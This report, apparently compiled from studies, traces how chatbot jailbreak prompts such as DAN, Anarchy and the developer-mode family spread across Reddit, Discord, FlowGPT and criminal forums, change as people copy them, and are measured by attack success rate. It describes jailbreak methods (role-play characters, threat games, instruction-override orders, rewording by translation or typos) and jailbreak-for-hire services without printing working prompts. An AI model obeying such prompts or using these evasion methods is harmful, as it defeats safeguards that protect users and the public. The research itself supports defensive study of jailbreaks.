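# How adversarial prompts spread and persist across users and model versions

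## What adversarial prompts are and three ways they can persist

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. Companies that offer these models to the public try to limit their output, so that a chatbot will refuse to write a phishing email or explain how to make a weapon. An adversarial prompt is text written to get past those limits. People were writing them for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, within weeks of its release in late November 2022, and have since traded them on forums, chat servers and dedicated websites.

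The two main kinds of adversarial prompt differ in who supplies the text. A jailbreak comes from the user, who wants an answer that the developer has trained the model to refuse. Vice explained the term early on by comparing it to jailbreaking an iPhone to run unsanctioned apps. A prompt injection comes from an outsider, who hides instructions in something the model will read on a user's behalf. For example, a user might ask an assistant to compare kettles, and one shop's page might contain hidden text telling any AI system to recommend that shop's kettle. If the assistant obeys, the user is the victim. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction and attributes prompt injection to the design of language models, which receive instructions and data through a single channel.

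Writers don't always keep these terms separate. Willison (2024), a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) classes jailbreaking as one category of prompt injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats the two as successive steps of one attack, in which the injection gets the attacker's text into the model's input and a jailbreak inside that text then loosens the model's restraints. For understanding spread, it is useful to distinguish them by who supplies the text, because jailbreaks spread when people want to copy them, while an injection can reach a model whose user has never heard of prompt injection.

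### Exploit and payload

Many of the jailbreaks that people share come in two parts. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, a study of jailbreaks from 2023, call them the exploit and the payload. The exploit is the wording that defeats the safeguard. The payload is the particular forbidden request. With the working part left out, a shared jailbreak looks like this:

> [wording meant to make the model set its rules aside] [INSERT PROMPT HERE]

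The second slot is a convention that appeared on JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded jailbreaks and voted on them in 2023 and 2024. Visitors only had to replace the placeholder with their own question. The question can be harmless. For example, Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Fortune (2023) that he had used a jailbreak to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament.

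*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, describes a jailbreak as a transformation *T* that turns a harmful request into a new prompt, *T*(request). If *T* only puts a fixed text *e* before the request *p*, the same *e* can be reused with every *p*. If *T* instead builds a long story around one specific request, the next request needs a new story. Piet and colleagues argue that a single-purpose jailbreak takes work to write, and then nobody else can use it for anything else. People post universal jailbreaks, meaning exploits that work with many payloads, because strangers can copy them and reuse that work.

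Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are universal, but their own sorting only partly supports this. They started with 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks in an earlier collection and confirmed about 900 as universal. The rest included many role-play scenarios written for one purpose, along with prompts that were not jailbreaks. People therefore do share single-purpose prompts, at least on sites devoted to role-play, although these prompts are of no use to a reader who wants something different.

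The same study also tests whether a jailbreak is universal. Software separates a suspect prompt into exploit and payload, attaches the exploit to ten other harmful requests, each of a different type, and sends them to a small model. If the model refuses, the exploit is too weak. If it ignores the new requests and keeps answering the original one, the harmful replies are all of one type, and the prompt was single-purpose. The study counts harmful replies of five or more types as proof of a universal jailbreak.

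The industry has started to grade jailbreaks partly on this property. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a draft rating scheme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak that works for one specific action scores zero on scope, and one that works unaltered across at least two unrelated categories of attack scores three. The scheme gives the most weight, though, to what the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do by other means.

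"Universal" refers only to payloads. Researchers call it transfer when an exploit also works on models other than the one its author tried it on.

### The layers between a prompt and an answer

The innermost safeguard is the model's own training. After a model has learned to write, its developer trains it further on human judgements of good and bad replies, which teaches it to refuse certain requests. This learned behaviour is stored in the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so changing it means producing a new model version.

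The remaining safeguards are outside the model's weights. An operator can put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. Separate classifiers can check the prompt before the model reads it, or the answer before the user does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built one of each and named them Constitutional Classifiers. In its tests, as reported in Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks*, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a version of Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased computing by nearly 24%. Other measures, listed by NIST, include monitoring user activity, checking identities and banning accounts whose owners appear to mean harm.

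The outer layers of defence can be changed quickly. A company can rewrite a system prompt or close an account within a day, and *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) says more generally that defences outside the model are practical to update as attacks change. Piet and colleagues retrained their experimental detector every week because a detector left alone grows less accurate as prompts change. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described "rapid response systems" for blocking attack campaigns as the company becomes aware of them (quoted in Willison, *Prompt injection*, 2025). Refusal training is slower to change, because retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that, according to Piet and colleagues, its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks.

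"Months" is a rule of thumb. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, said in December 2022 that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. A developer can evidently release a slightly changed model much sooner than an entirely new one. The changed model is still a new version, and people who relied on the old one may notice other differences.

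When a jailbreak stops working, outsiders often can't tell which part of the system changed. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of jailbreaks that people had shared online, found that many prompts that worked on earlier versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, failed on the November 2023 version. The researchers got refusals even when they attached the same prompts to a harmless sum, 1 + 1, so something in the system was reacting to the jailbreak text regardless of the request. They guessed that it was an undisclosed safeguard, but the test could not show whether the safeguard was in the model's weights or in a separate filter in front of the model.

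A more recent case is no clearer. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks after Amazon reported a jailbreak and the US government restricted the model's export. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reported that the model would return under the same name with a wider safety margin that would block some clearly harmless requests. Techzine considered the jailbreak minor.

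### What a success rate measures

The usual measure of how well an adversarial prompt works is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge (a person or another model) finds that the model produced the forbidden content. Suppose a tester asks a model 20 forbidden questions five times each with an exploit attached, and the judge finds forbidden content in 30 of the 100 replies. The attack success rate is 0.30. If the model also produces forbidden content in 10 of 100 replies without the exploit, the baseline is 0.10, and the exploit accounts only for the difference of 0.20.

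In *SoK*'s definition, the judge checks the reply against the original request, because the disguised version may no longer resemble it. Shen and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if it described the subject of a question without answering it.

Tests of 55 jailbreaks on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, across 13 categories of forbidden question, show how much the baseline can vary.

| Category of question | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
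|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 categories | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| Illegal activity | 0.053 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
| Political lobbying | 0.967 | 0.896 | 1.000 |

The jailbreaks greatly increased the success rate of requests about illegal activity. For political lobbying, the average jailbreak lowered it, because the model nearly always answered a plain question and some of the role-plays got in the way. In one, the model stayed in character and declined to write campaign emails because its character had other interests. A success rate of 0.9 can therefore mean that a jailbreak is powerful or that the model would rarely have refused without it.

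A low success rate can make a prompt look less useful than it is. If a prompt succeeds on one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the figure is rough, but a patient user may still find a prompt that mostly fails worth keeping.

### DAN, and three senses of persistence

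In December 2022, Walker, a 22-year-old student who gave The Washington Post only his first name, posted a prompt on Reddit to make ChatGPT play a character called DAN. The name was short for "Do Anything Now", and the character did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, dates the prompt to 15 December. Walker told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that the prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing, and that he meant the character to be neutral, unlike the "evil" versions of ChatGPT that others were making.

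Within days, some users found that the original DAN prompt no longer worked. They suspected OpenAI was responsible, but the company declined to comment. Other Reddit users changed the wording until the prompt worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0, which went viral in February 2023, kept the character and added a game with penalties for breaking character.

Did DAN persist? It depends on which of three things one means.

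A prompt's text may stay in circulation. Posts and archives can show that people copied a prompt, but not that it worked. Shen and colleagues found the original DAN prompt and its close variants online from 8 January to 11 October 2023. The starting date is later than Walker's post because a survey can only date what it collects. After that, people used the prompts as examples to study or cite. *JailMeter* (2026), a method for judging jailbreak attempts, includes in its test data a set of hand-written prompts from various platforms under the label DAN. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to jailbreaks, still gives DAN as a standard example. Neither use is evidence that Walker's wording has any effect on a current model.

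The same text may also still work, which only a test on a particular model version can establish. Fortune found in April 2023 that another role-play prompt of the period worked only occasionally on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. For the 55 jailbreaks in the table, which include DAN prompts, the average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 0.685 on the March 2023 version, 0.671 in June and 0.103 in November. A prompt can keep circulating after it stops working, or still work after people stop sharing it. Anyone who kept a copy of Vicuna, an openly published model that Shen and colleagues also tested, has the same weights today as in 2023, so a DAN prompt that worked on it then should still work, even if nobody has posted that prompt for years.

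Finally, a prompt's method may still work when the prompt is reworded. DAN 2.0 succeeded when the original DAN text was failing. DAN's method is role-play, which NIST explains as setting a model's readiness to follow instructions against its safety training. Shen and colleagues reworded jailbreaks that the November version had mostly blocked, using machine translation, paraphrase or scattered typing errors, and the average success rate rose from 0.103 to between 0.27 and 0.39. *The Promptware Kill Chain* claims that any particular jailbreak loses its effect as companies update their models and filters, but the underlying weakness remains.

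This last sense is the hardest to define, because someone has to decide how much a prompt can change before it counts as a different method. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by similarity of wording, and the name DAN is among the typical words of at least four of their eleven largest groups. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) instead sorts prompts by mechanism into seven classes, including one for impersonation and fiction and another for persuasion. DAN 5.0 could plausibly go in either, since it uses both a character and threats. Whether it reworded the old method or partly introduced a new one matters for safety fixes. A fix that recognises Walker's sentences may not stop the role-play, and one that catches the role-play may still miss the threats.

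## How jailbreak prompts travel between users and platforms

Tracing a jailbreak from one website to another requires collecting dated posts from many places and matching the texts. Shen and colleagues did this in what they describe as the first systematic study of jailbreaks in circulation. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted in 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023, and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. An earlier version of the study covered only six months and counted 666, the number that *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) repeats.

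| Type of source | Prompts collected | Jailbreaks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Three Reddit forums | 1,055 | 425 |
| Six Discord servers | 1,106 | 469 |
| Three prompt-sharing websites | 12,763 | 509 |
| Two existing datasets | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 15,140 | 1,405 |

The Reddit forums were r/ChatGPT, r/ChatGPTPromptGenius and r/ChatGPTJailbreak (which Reddit later banned). Discord is a chat service made up of separate communities, called servers, that people join through invitation links. The researchers searched a public directory of servers for "ChatGPT", checked the 20 results with the most members, and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts. The websites were JailbreakChat, FlowGPT (where people publish prompts for others to use) and AIPRM (a browser extension with a library of prompts).

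The researchers mostly let users decide what counted as a jailbreak. They looked for posts that people had tagged "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", or that had the word "jailbreak" in the title or text, and they treated everything on JailbreakChat and r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a candidate. Software then extracted the prompts from the Reddit and Discord posts, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. Three people also independently labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). So people can recognise jailbreaks consistently, but the original tags may still have been wrong. Jailbreaks posted without a tag would also have been missing from much of the collection.

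About 9% of the texts were jailbreaks, but this figure doesn't estimate how common jailbreaks are among the prompts people share, because the collection method varied by source. The researchers took only the jailbreaks from r/ChatGPT, while 84% of the texts came from FlowGPT and AIPRM, which host prompts for every purpose.

### From Reddit and Discord to websites

In 2023, new jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord before they appeared on websites. Shen and colleagues tracked groups of similarly worded jailbreaks and recorded when each group first appeared in each source. Websites were on average 23 days behind. The group around the original DAN prompt appeared on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, and variants began appearing on other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later.

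The 23-day average lag is a rough figure because each date records only when a prompt was first seen in one of the 14 sources. The collection's first copy of DAN appeared 24 days after Walker's original post, so the error in that one date is as large as the average lag. Each group also includes variants, so the text that reached a website may have differed from the one on Reddit.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute the change to sites where users can publish a jailbreak together with a model to run it on. Visitors can open a ready-made chatbot and type a question without copying a prompt into ChatGPT. Reddit and Discord then become places to advertise the chatbot.

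In practice, "websites" here means FlowGPT, because the prompts from JailbreakChat end in May 2023 and those from AIPRM in June. The Discord sample shrank too, as one of the six servers yielded no prompts after April and two others none after September. Because the researchers chose the servers before they began collecting, the figures would show a decline in Discord even if people had only moved to new servers there. The study is good evidence that FlowGPT became a major source of jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that people stopped sharing them elsewhere.

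### Prompts that people tried to keep private

One group of prompts spread much more slowly. Shen and colleagues call it "Anarchy", after a word that recurs in prompts meant to draw unethical answers from a model. It first appeared on Discord on 3 April 2023, reached a website 109 days later, in late July, and reached Reddit after 142 days, in late August. It was last seen anywhere on 9 September, less than three weeks after reaching Reddit.

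The researchers found people on Discord explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The researchers think the delay may have been intentional. This seems likely, although a slow spread could also mean that few people outside the server wanted the prompts. The requests show that some users expected a jailbreak to stop working sooner if it became public. It is unknown whether secrecy kept these prompts working longer, because finding out would require repeated tests during the months when they were private.

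"Anarchy" is also unusual because the researchers could join the server where people made these requests. If a group kept its prompts on a server with stricter admission and all its members complied with them, the group would not appear in the data.

### One-time and persistent sharers

Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had posted jailbreaks, 632 of which (78.7%) had posted only one. They infer that most sharers are amateurs whose prompts are of uncertain quality. Readers tested some of the prompts and often commented on whether they worked.

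The researchers counted 28 accounts that had worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. These accounts made up 3.5% of the total and supplied roughly 250 prompts, or 18% of the collection. Accounts that shared only once supplied about 45%. Most of the jailbreaks would still have appeared if the platforms had closed all 28 persistent accounts on the first day.

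However, the persistent accounts may have mattered more than their share of the texts suggests. The most active one posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, from February to October 2023. Its owner discussed strategy with other users and quickly moved from prompts for GPT-3.5 to ones for GPT-4 and Google's Bard chatbot. Someone who does this brings a working method to new models while others are still sharing the old text. On FlowGPT, which requires users to name a prompt's target model, 90% of jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and fewer than 3% for GPT-4.

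Counting accounts can overstate how many people share jailbreak prompts. Someone who opens a new account for each post looks like several one-time sharers, and someone who uses different names on Reddit and FlowGPT is counted twice. Both errors make sharing look more scattered than it is. The count also leaves out people who copied prompts but never posted any.

### A snapshot from 2025

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected adversarial prompts from public forums between January and May 2025. Its software checked Reddit, Discord, Twitter/X, GitHub and security forums every hour. It selected posts that used enough words from a list of 127 security terms, and a language model then judged whether each post was relevant. This produced 352 candidates, and 198 remained after the researchers discarded unreadable files and prompts that were nearly identical in meaning to others.

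They then rewrote each prompt in 71 ways, for example by translating it, encoding it or adding an emotional appeal, and sent the results to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Where the software found the prompt | Prompts | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 (42.9%) | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 (31.3%) | 2.1% |
| GitHub | 36 (18.2%) | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 15 (7.6%) | 1.7% |

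In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi and colleagues describe the Discord prompts as "first-seen" there and argue that jailbreaks develop on Discord before moving to slower platforms. Their data cannot establish this, because they took a single snapshot and did not follow any prompt from one site to another. They describe their diagram of a jailbreak spreading across five platforms as a hypothetical example. Their software found 42.9% of its prompts on Discord, while the share in Shen and colleagues' collection was 33%. The two figures aren't comparable, because *PrompTrend* did not monitor FlowGPT or any similar website. For the same reason, it can't show whether the move to websites in late 2023 lasted.

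The overall success rate of 2.0% looks very low partly because it averages over so many rewritten versions. A prompt that defeated every model in one of its 71 forms and failed in all the others would score only 1.4%. Someone who takes a prompt from Discord cares whether one version works, and the average is a poor measure of that. The paper also reports success rates of 11% and 17% for prompts it rates as low and moderate risk, from a smaller set of 22,152 tests, which are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 2%. The ranking of the sources may be more reliable than the rates, though the differences between sources are small.

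### Selling access to jailbreaks

Some people sell jailbreaks, usually as access to a chatbot whose prompt the buyer never sees. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, dated between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 25 that advertised 14 such services. The first appeared on Hack Forums on 12 April 2023. Sellers promised that the chatbots would produce malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites.

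Sellers can build these services in two main ways. They can pay for access to a commercial model and use software to add a jailbreak before every customer message, or they can run an uncensored model, which anyone can download and which has no restrictions on what it will write. Lin and colleagues obtained nine services and classed three as relying on jailbreak prompts. Jailbreak-based services tended to be cheaper. Prices across all services ran from $5 to $199 a month, compared with $399 for one piece of conventional malware on the same forums.

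The low price makes sense if customers can get the same thing for free. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes a forum post by people who claimed to be the developers of one service, written when it closed. They complained about press coverage and said anyone could match their product by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT.

Sales figures are a poor guide to how many people use these services. Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to WormGPT, the best-known service, which had received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. But when the researchers paid for WormGPT, they never received access, and the same happened with FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT. Other buyers also complained about WormGPT on the forums, so some of the $28,325 came from people who got nothing for it.

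An advertisement can stay online after the service it sells has stopped working. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still online, but only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three of the other five had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they ran on.

Lin and colleagues also found 198 free chatbots on FlowGPT and Poe, a similar site owned by Quora, that produced malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages when the researchers asked. The creators of 143 had left their jailbreak prompts visible to everyone. These chatbots are the packaged jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues noticed in the autumn of 2023. FlowGPT's counters suggest that people used them heavily, with an average of about 10,600 uses per chatbot, against 3,800 for 100 popular chatbots without malicious functions. A study that counts posted texts would record each of these chatbots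 as one jailbreak, however often people used it.

Many of the 10,600 uses may have been for role-play rather than crime, because the researchers had narrowed their search with a classifier for sexual and other unsuitable content before testing for malicious code. A few very popular chatbots could also account for most of the average. Still, the counts show that jailbreaks had an audience well beyond the 803 accounts that posted them. Lin and colleagues reported the chatbots to both companies in the autumn of 2023. The following March, 70% of those on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT were still available.

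### Criminal forums up to 2026

The most recent evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues, who searched a University of Cambridge archive of cybercrime forums for AI-related terms. They obtained 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025, then extended the sample to July 2026. Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers read about 3,200 of them closely.

They found that discussion of purpose-built criminal chatbots had declined since early 2024. Forum members had mostly gone back to looking for jailbreaks for mainstream models, and from late 2024 they complained that these were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. These are users' reports, and nobody tested the prompts. Some members accepted slower and less capable models and switched to sharing established jailbreaks for ones they could download and run themselves, where no company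 can change the model or add a filter. An earlier search of three underground forums, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found a similar do-it-yourself trade. Of 32 listings that involved uncensored models, 20 promoted a finished application and the other 12 shared instructions for building one.

In the first half of 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, but the methods had become more elaborate. One method that a member posted that spring required several pieces of software and models from two companies. Repeating a procedure like this takes more skill than copying a block of text, which presumably limits how far it spreads. Forum members also traded accounts on the main chatbot services, and Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams in which sellers offered access to Claude that they did not have.

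The researchers found little sign that any of this helped people commit crimes. They saw no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with jailbroken chatbots, and more experienced members often didn't need a jailbreak because they were asking for ordinary programming help. Hughes and colleagues accept that someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it, but they argue that a member who could demonstrate a repeatable method would gain status, and that sellers would use it in their advertising. They do find such evidence where AI has been useful to forum members, for instance in producing large numbers of low-quality web pages for advertising money. Their argument is reasonable for the open forums they studied, which anyone can join, but it applies less well to closed groups, whose members don't need to advertise to strangers.

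Hughes and colleagues also suggest measuring jailbreaks by the price of forbidden output. Some forum members sell such output, including fake nude images of real people, which one seller offered for a dollar each in 2023. If safeguards improve, these images should become harder to produce and their price should rise. The measure would be indirect, because prices also depend on demand and on how many people run models without safeguards, but it would not require researchers to see the prompts or anyone to publish them.

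### Private sharing and actual use

All of these studies depend on what outsiders can find. Discord had 689 million registered users in December 2025, according to *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), and Shen and colleagues' six servers were a tiny part of Discord even in 2023. Users can also edit or delete their messages, and people who arrive later cannot see the earlier versions. On Telegram, another messaging service, *TeleHunt* (2026) distinguishes public communities, which anyone can search for, from those that require an invitation link and those where an administrator approves each member. Researchers who get into a group may still not recognise what they are reading. *PrompTrend*'s software relied on a list of security terms, but people in Discord's cybercrime communities often use their own expressions, according to *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online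 Communication* (2026).

None of the 198 prompts that Gasmi and colleagues studied scored above 47 on a 100-point risk scale. They conclude that more dangerous prompts probably stay in private or criminal channels. The "Anarchy" requests give this some support. But the scores would look the same if very dangerous prompts were rare, and a collection of public posts can't show which explanation is right.

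Public posts also don't show what people do with a prompt once they have it. Logs of real conversations could help, such as WildChat, which comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses 2.5 million of these conversations, from March 2023 to July 2025, to study how people's use of chatbots changes over time. A researcher could search the same log for known jailbreaks and see when people began and stopped using them. However, people with something to hide had good reason to avoid a service that published its logs. It would also be hard to count the users of a jailbreak. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled form of their internet address, so one person can appear as several, and many of its conversations repeat the same template, as if a program had sent them.

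## How prompts change as people copy them

Some people repost a jailbreak almost word for word, while others keep the idea and rewrite most of the text. People who post a jailbreak often don't say where they found the wording, so researchers usually have to infer copying from resemblance. If two posts share several hundred words in the same order, almost certainly either one copies the other or both copy an older text. If they share only the idea of a chatbot playing a lawless character, the second author may have copied the first or thought of it independently.

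### Grouping prompts by wording

Shen and colleagues measured resemblance by edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They converted the distances into similarity scores. Their appendix doesn't give the formula, so the example here assumes a common one, on which identical texts score 1:

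> similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The sentences "Please be quiet." and "Please be quick." each have 16 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. Two substitutions turn one into the other, so their similarity is 1 − 2/16, or 0.875. "Stop talking." is much closer in meaning to "Please be quiet.", but turning one into the other takes 13 edits, so their similarity is only 0.19. Because the score depends only on wording, it will group prompts that differ by a few words, even if those words matter a great deal, and separate prompts that use the same trick in different words.

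Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks and linked two prompts when their similarity was above 0.5. The first six months of data contained 666 jailbreaks, which form 221,445 pairs. Only about 1,000 of those pairs (0.457%) were linked, so two jailbreaks picked at random almost never had much wording in common.

The researchers then used the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in a network. It groups prompts to increase modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside clusters minus the share expected if the same number of links fell at random. The algorithm starts with each prompt in its own cluster and moves prompts one at a time into neighbouring clusters whenever a move raises modularity. When no move raises it further, the algorithm treats each cluster as a single point and repeats the process.

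On the six-month data, the Louvain algorithm found 74 clusters with a modularity of 0.816. Two other algorithms found 74 and 77 clusters, with modularities of 0.812 and 0.813, so the choice among the three made little difference. The similarity threshold probably matters more. Shen and colleagues chose 0.5 after looking at the distribution of similarities, and a stricter threshold would have removed links and split some clusters.

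### Large and small families

In the full year of data, the method produced 131 prompt families. Of these, 90.84% had fewer than nine prompts, and they lasted 42 days on average between the first and last sighting. The larger families lasted an average of 208 days across seven sources. (The percentage works out to 119 small families, which leaves 12 large ones, although Shen and colleagues list only 11.)

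A family with more prompts will usually have a longer span for purely statistical reasons, so the longer spans of the larger families don't show that their prompts were better. If people posted at random times over a year, two posts would be about 122 days apart on average, while the first and last of nine posts would be about 292 days apart. Family size also limits the number of sources, because a family of two prompts can't appear in seven places.

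Large families also don't seem to have had much better prompts. Fifty-five jailbreaks from large families had an average success rate of 0.685 on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, while a random sample of 129 from the smaller families averaged 0.644. Fifty of those 129 succeeded more than 80% of the time, and 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time. These effective prompts may have attracted few copies because their authors posted them somewhere obscure, or posted them when a well-known prompt already worked.

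### Tight and loose families

Families also differ in how closely their members resemble one another, which Shen and colleagues measured using closeness. The standard definition of a prompt's closeness is the inverse of its average distance from the other members of its family, where distance is the number of links on the shortest route between two prompts. If every member links directly to every other, they all score 1. If a family has three prompts, A, B and C, and B links to both A and C, but A and C are too different to be linked, then B scores 1, A and C each score 0.67, and the family average is 0.78. A series of rewrites can therefore leave a family's most distant members with little wording in common.

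The six-month version of the study gives these figures for the eight largest families. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Family | Prompts | Average length in tokens | Average closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtualization | 9 | 850 | 0.975 |
| Advanced | 35 | 923 | 0.929 |
| Start Prompt | 32 | 1,043 | 0.858 |
| Toxic | 23 | 426 | 0.725 |
| Opposite | 19 | 443 | 0.720 |
| Basic (includes the original DAN) | 43 | 415 | 0.710 |
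| Anarchy | 18 | 463 | 0.683 |
| Guidelines | 17 | 288 | 0.590 |

The "Advanced" family, whose prompts ask ChatGPT to simulate a fictional developer mode, is strong evidence that people copied long texts largely intact. Its 35 prompts averaged 923 tokens, and its closeness of 0.929 implies that most pairs were directly linked. People writing independently are very unlikely to have produced so much matching text. The links don't prove exact copying, though, because two prompts can pass the 0.5 similarity threshold for a link even when nearly half their characters differ.

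All three tight families have long prompts, and all five loose families have short ones. People may be more willing to edit a short prompt, or the pattern may be partly due to length itself. Renaming the character and adding two sentences changes a large share of a 288-token prompt but very little of a 1,043-token one.

People often renamed the character when they copied a prompt. The typical words of the "Basic" family include DUDE as well as DAN, those of the "Toxic" family include AIM, UCAR and RAYX, and those of the "Guidelines" family include PersonGPT and AntiGPT. In the "Basic" family, the parts that recurred most across prompts stressed that the character need not follow the rules. The names varied more, which makes sense if the name has little effect on whether the prompt works.

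Other changes were too large to trace by edit distance. The "Advanced" prompts combine several devices, including an order to disregard earlier instructions and a false story about something too recent for the model to know. The "Virtualization" prompts place DAN inside a fictional world and put the rest of the attack there. They appeared on 28 February 2023, seven weeks after the first "Basic" prompt in the collection. Their writers obviously knew DAN, but rewrote so much that the software counted the prompts as a separate family. The number of families, 131, is therefore a poor guide to how many were invented independently.

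### Longer prompts and ChatGPT updates

Jailbreaks tend to be longer than ordinary prompts. On Reddit in early 2023, they averaged 502 tokens, compared with 179 for ordinary prompts. Shen and colleagues think people generally need more instructions to confuse a model and get past its safeguards. Over their full year of data, jailbreaks grew longer, with increases around updates to ChatGPT. An obvious explanation is that the updates stopped some prompts from working, and people added text until those prompts worked again.

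The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. In an earlier version of the study, which compared prompts month by month from January to April 2023, Shen and colleagues reported the opposite trend, with jailbreaks getting shorter. They suggested that people preferred short prompts because they cost less and attract less attention. Since a trend in either direction can be plausibly explained, the trend alone is weak evidence of why people changed their prompts.

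The average length could also have risen because the collection changed. FlowGPT's share grew in late 2023, and the role-play prompts that Piet and colleagues discarded from the collection included 1,036 from FlowGPT, many of them long stories. A growing share of such stories would raise the average even if nobody lengthened an existing jailbreak. Some updates may also have let people send longer prompts. A better test would follow individual families and compare the length of new variants just before and after each update.

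It's also unclear whether length helps. Among the 55 jailbreaks from large families, the rank correlation between length and success rate was 0.156, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that longer prompts always have higher success rates. A correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. This counts against the idea that longer prompts generally work better. It doesn't rule out that extra text helped against particular updates, because the main tests used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which predates most of those updates.

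### Votes on JailbreakChat

The votes on JailbreakChat are some of the best evidence of which versions of a jailbreak people preferred. Logged-in users could vote a prompt up if it worked and down if it didn't, and they could change their vote later. The site sorted prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. On 9 June 2023 the leading prompt was Dev Mode v2, which has much the same wording as the "Advanced" family.

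A prompt's net votes depend on its exposure as well as its success. Visitors saw the leading prompt first and probably tried it first, so it had more chances to collect votes than an equally good prompt further down. An old prompt could also keep a high total after it stopped working, unless enough people changed their votes or voted it down.

Piet and colleagues recovered the voting record from 188 copies of the site's data in the Internet Archive, dated from 26 February to 27 December 2023. They excluded jailbreaks that needed several messages or had no placeholder for a payload, leaving 76. The archive had several copies from some days and none from others, so they assumed that votes changed at a steady rate between copies.

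They made up a simple model with two kinds of user to estimate which jailbreaks people might have used each day, because votes don't show this directly. In the model, novices want anything that works and are most likely to come across well-known prompts, so they choose in proportion to net votes. Experienced users follow the latest trends, so they choose in proportion to how fast a prompt is gaining votes. Novices never choose a prompt with negative net votes, and experienced users never choose one that is losing votes.

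Suppose the site lists only two prompts:

| | Net votes | Votes gained today | Share of novices | Share of experienced users | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older prompt | 300 | 1 | 75% | 10% | 42.5% |
| Newer prompt | 100 | 9 | 25% | 90% | 57.5% |

The overall shares assume equal numbers of novices and experienced users, so each is the average of the two columns before it. The newer prompt has the larger overall share, although it has only a third of the votes.

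For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks at random, with an equal chance each time of using the novice rule or the experienced one. This produced 3,000 examples over about ten months. These choices are simulated rather than observed, and the equal split is an assumption. In the example, the older prompt would take the lead if novices made up more than about 62% of users. That seems quite possible, since most accounts in Shen and colleagues' collection posted only one jailbreak, although people who post may differ from people who only read.

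The researchers also ignored each prompt's votes before its peak day, the day it received the most net votes, and treated that day as its first appearance. This was a practical way to date when a jailbreak became widely known, but it leaves out the earlier period, when people first discovered the jailbreak and prompts were already circulating. Piet and colleagues compared the first 150 characters of jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection with the 76 exploits, treated matching prompts as copies, and removed 18 copies because their dates conflicted with the peak days. Their data can therefore show one popular jailbreak displacing another, but not how an unknown one became popular.

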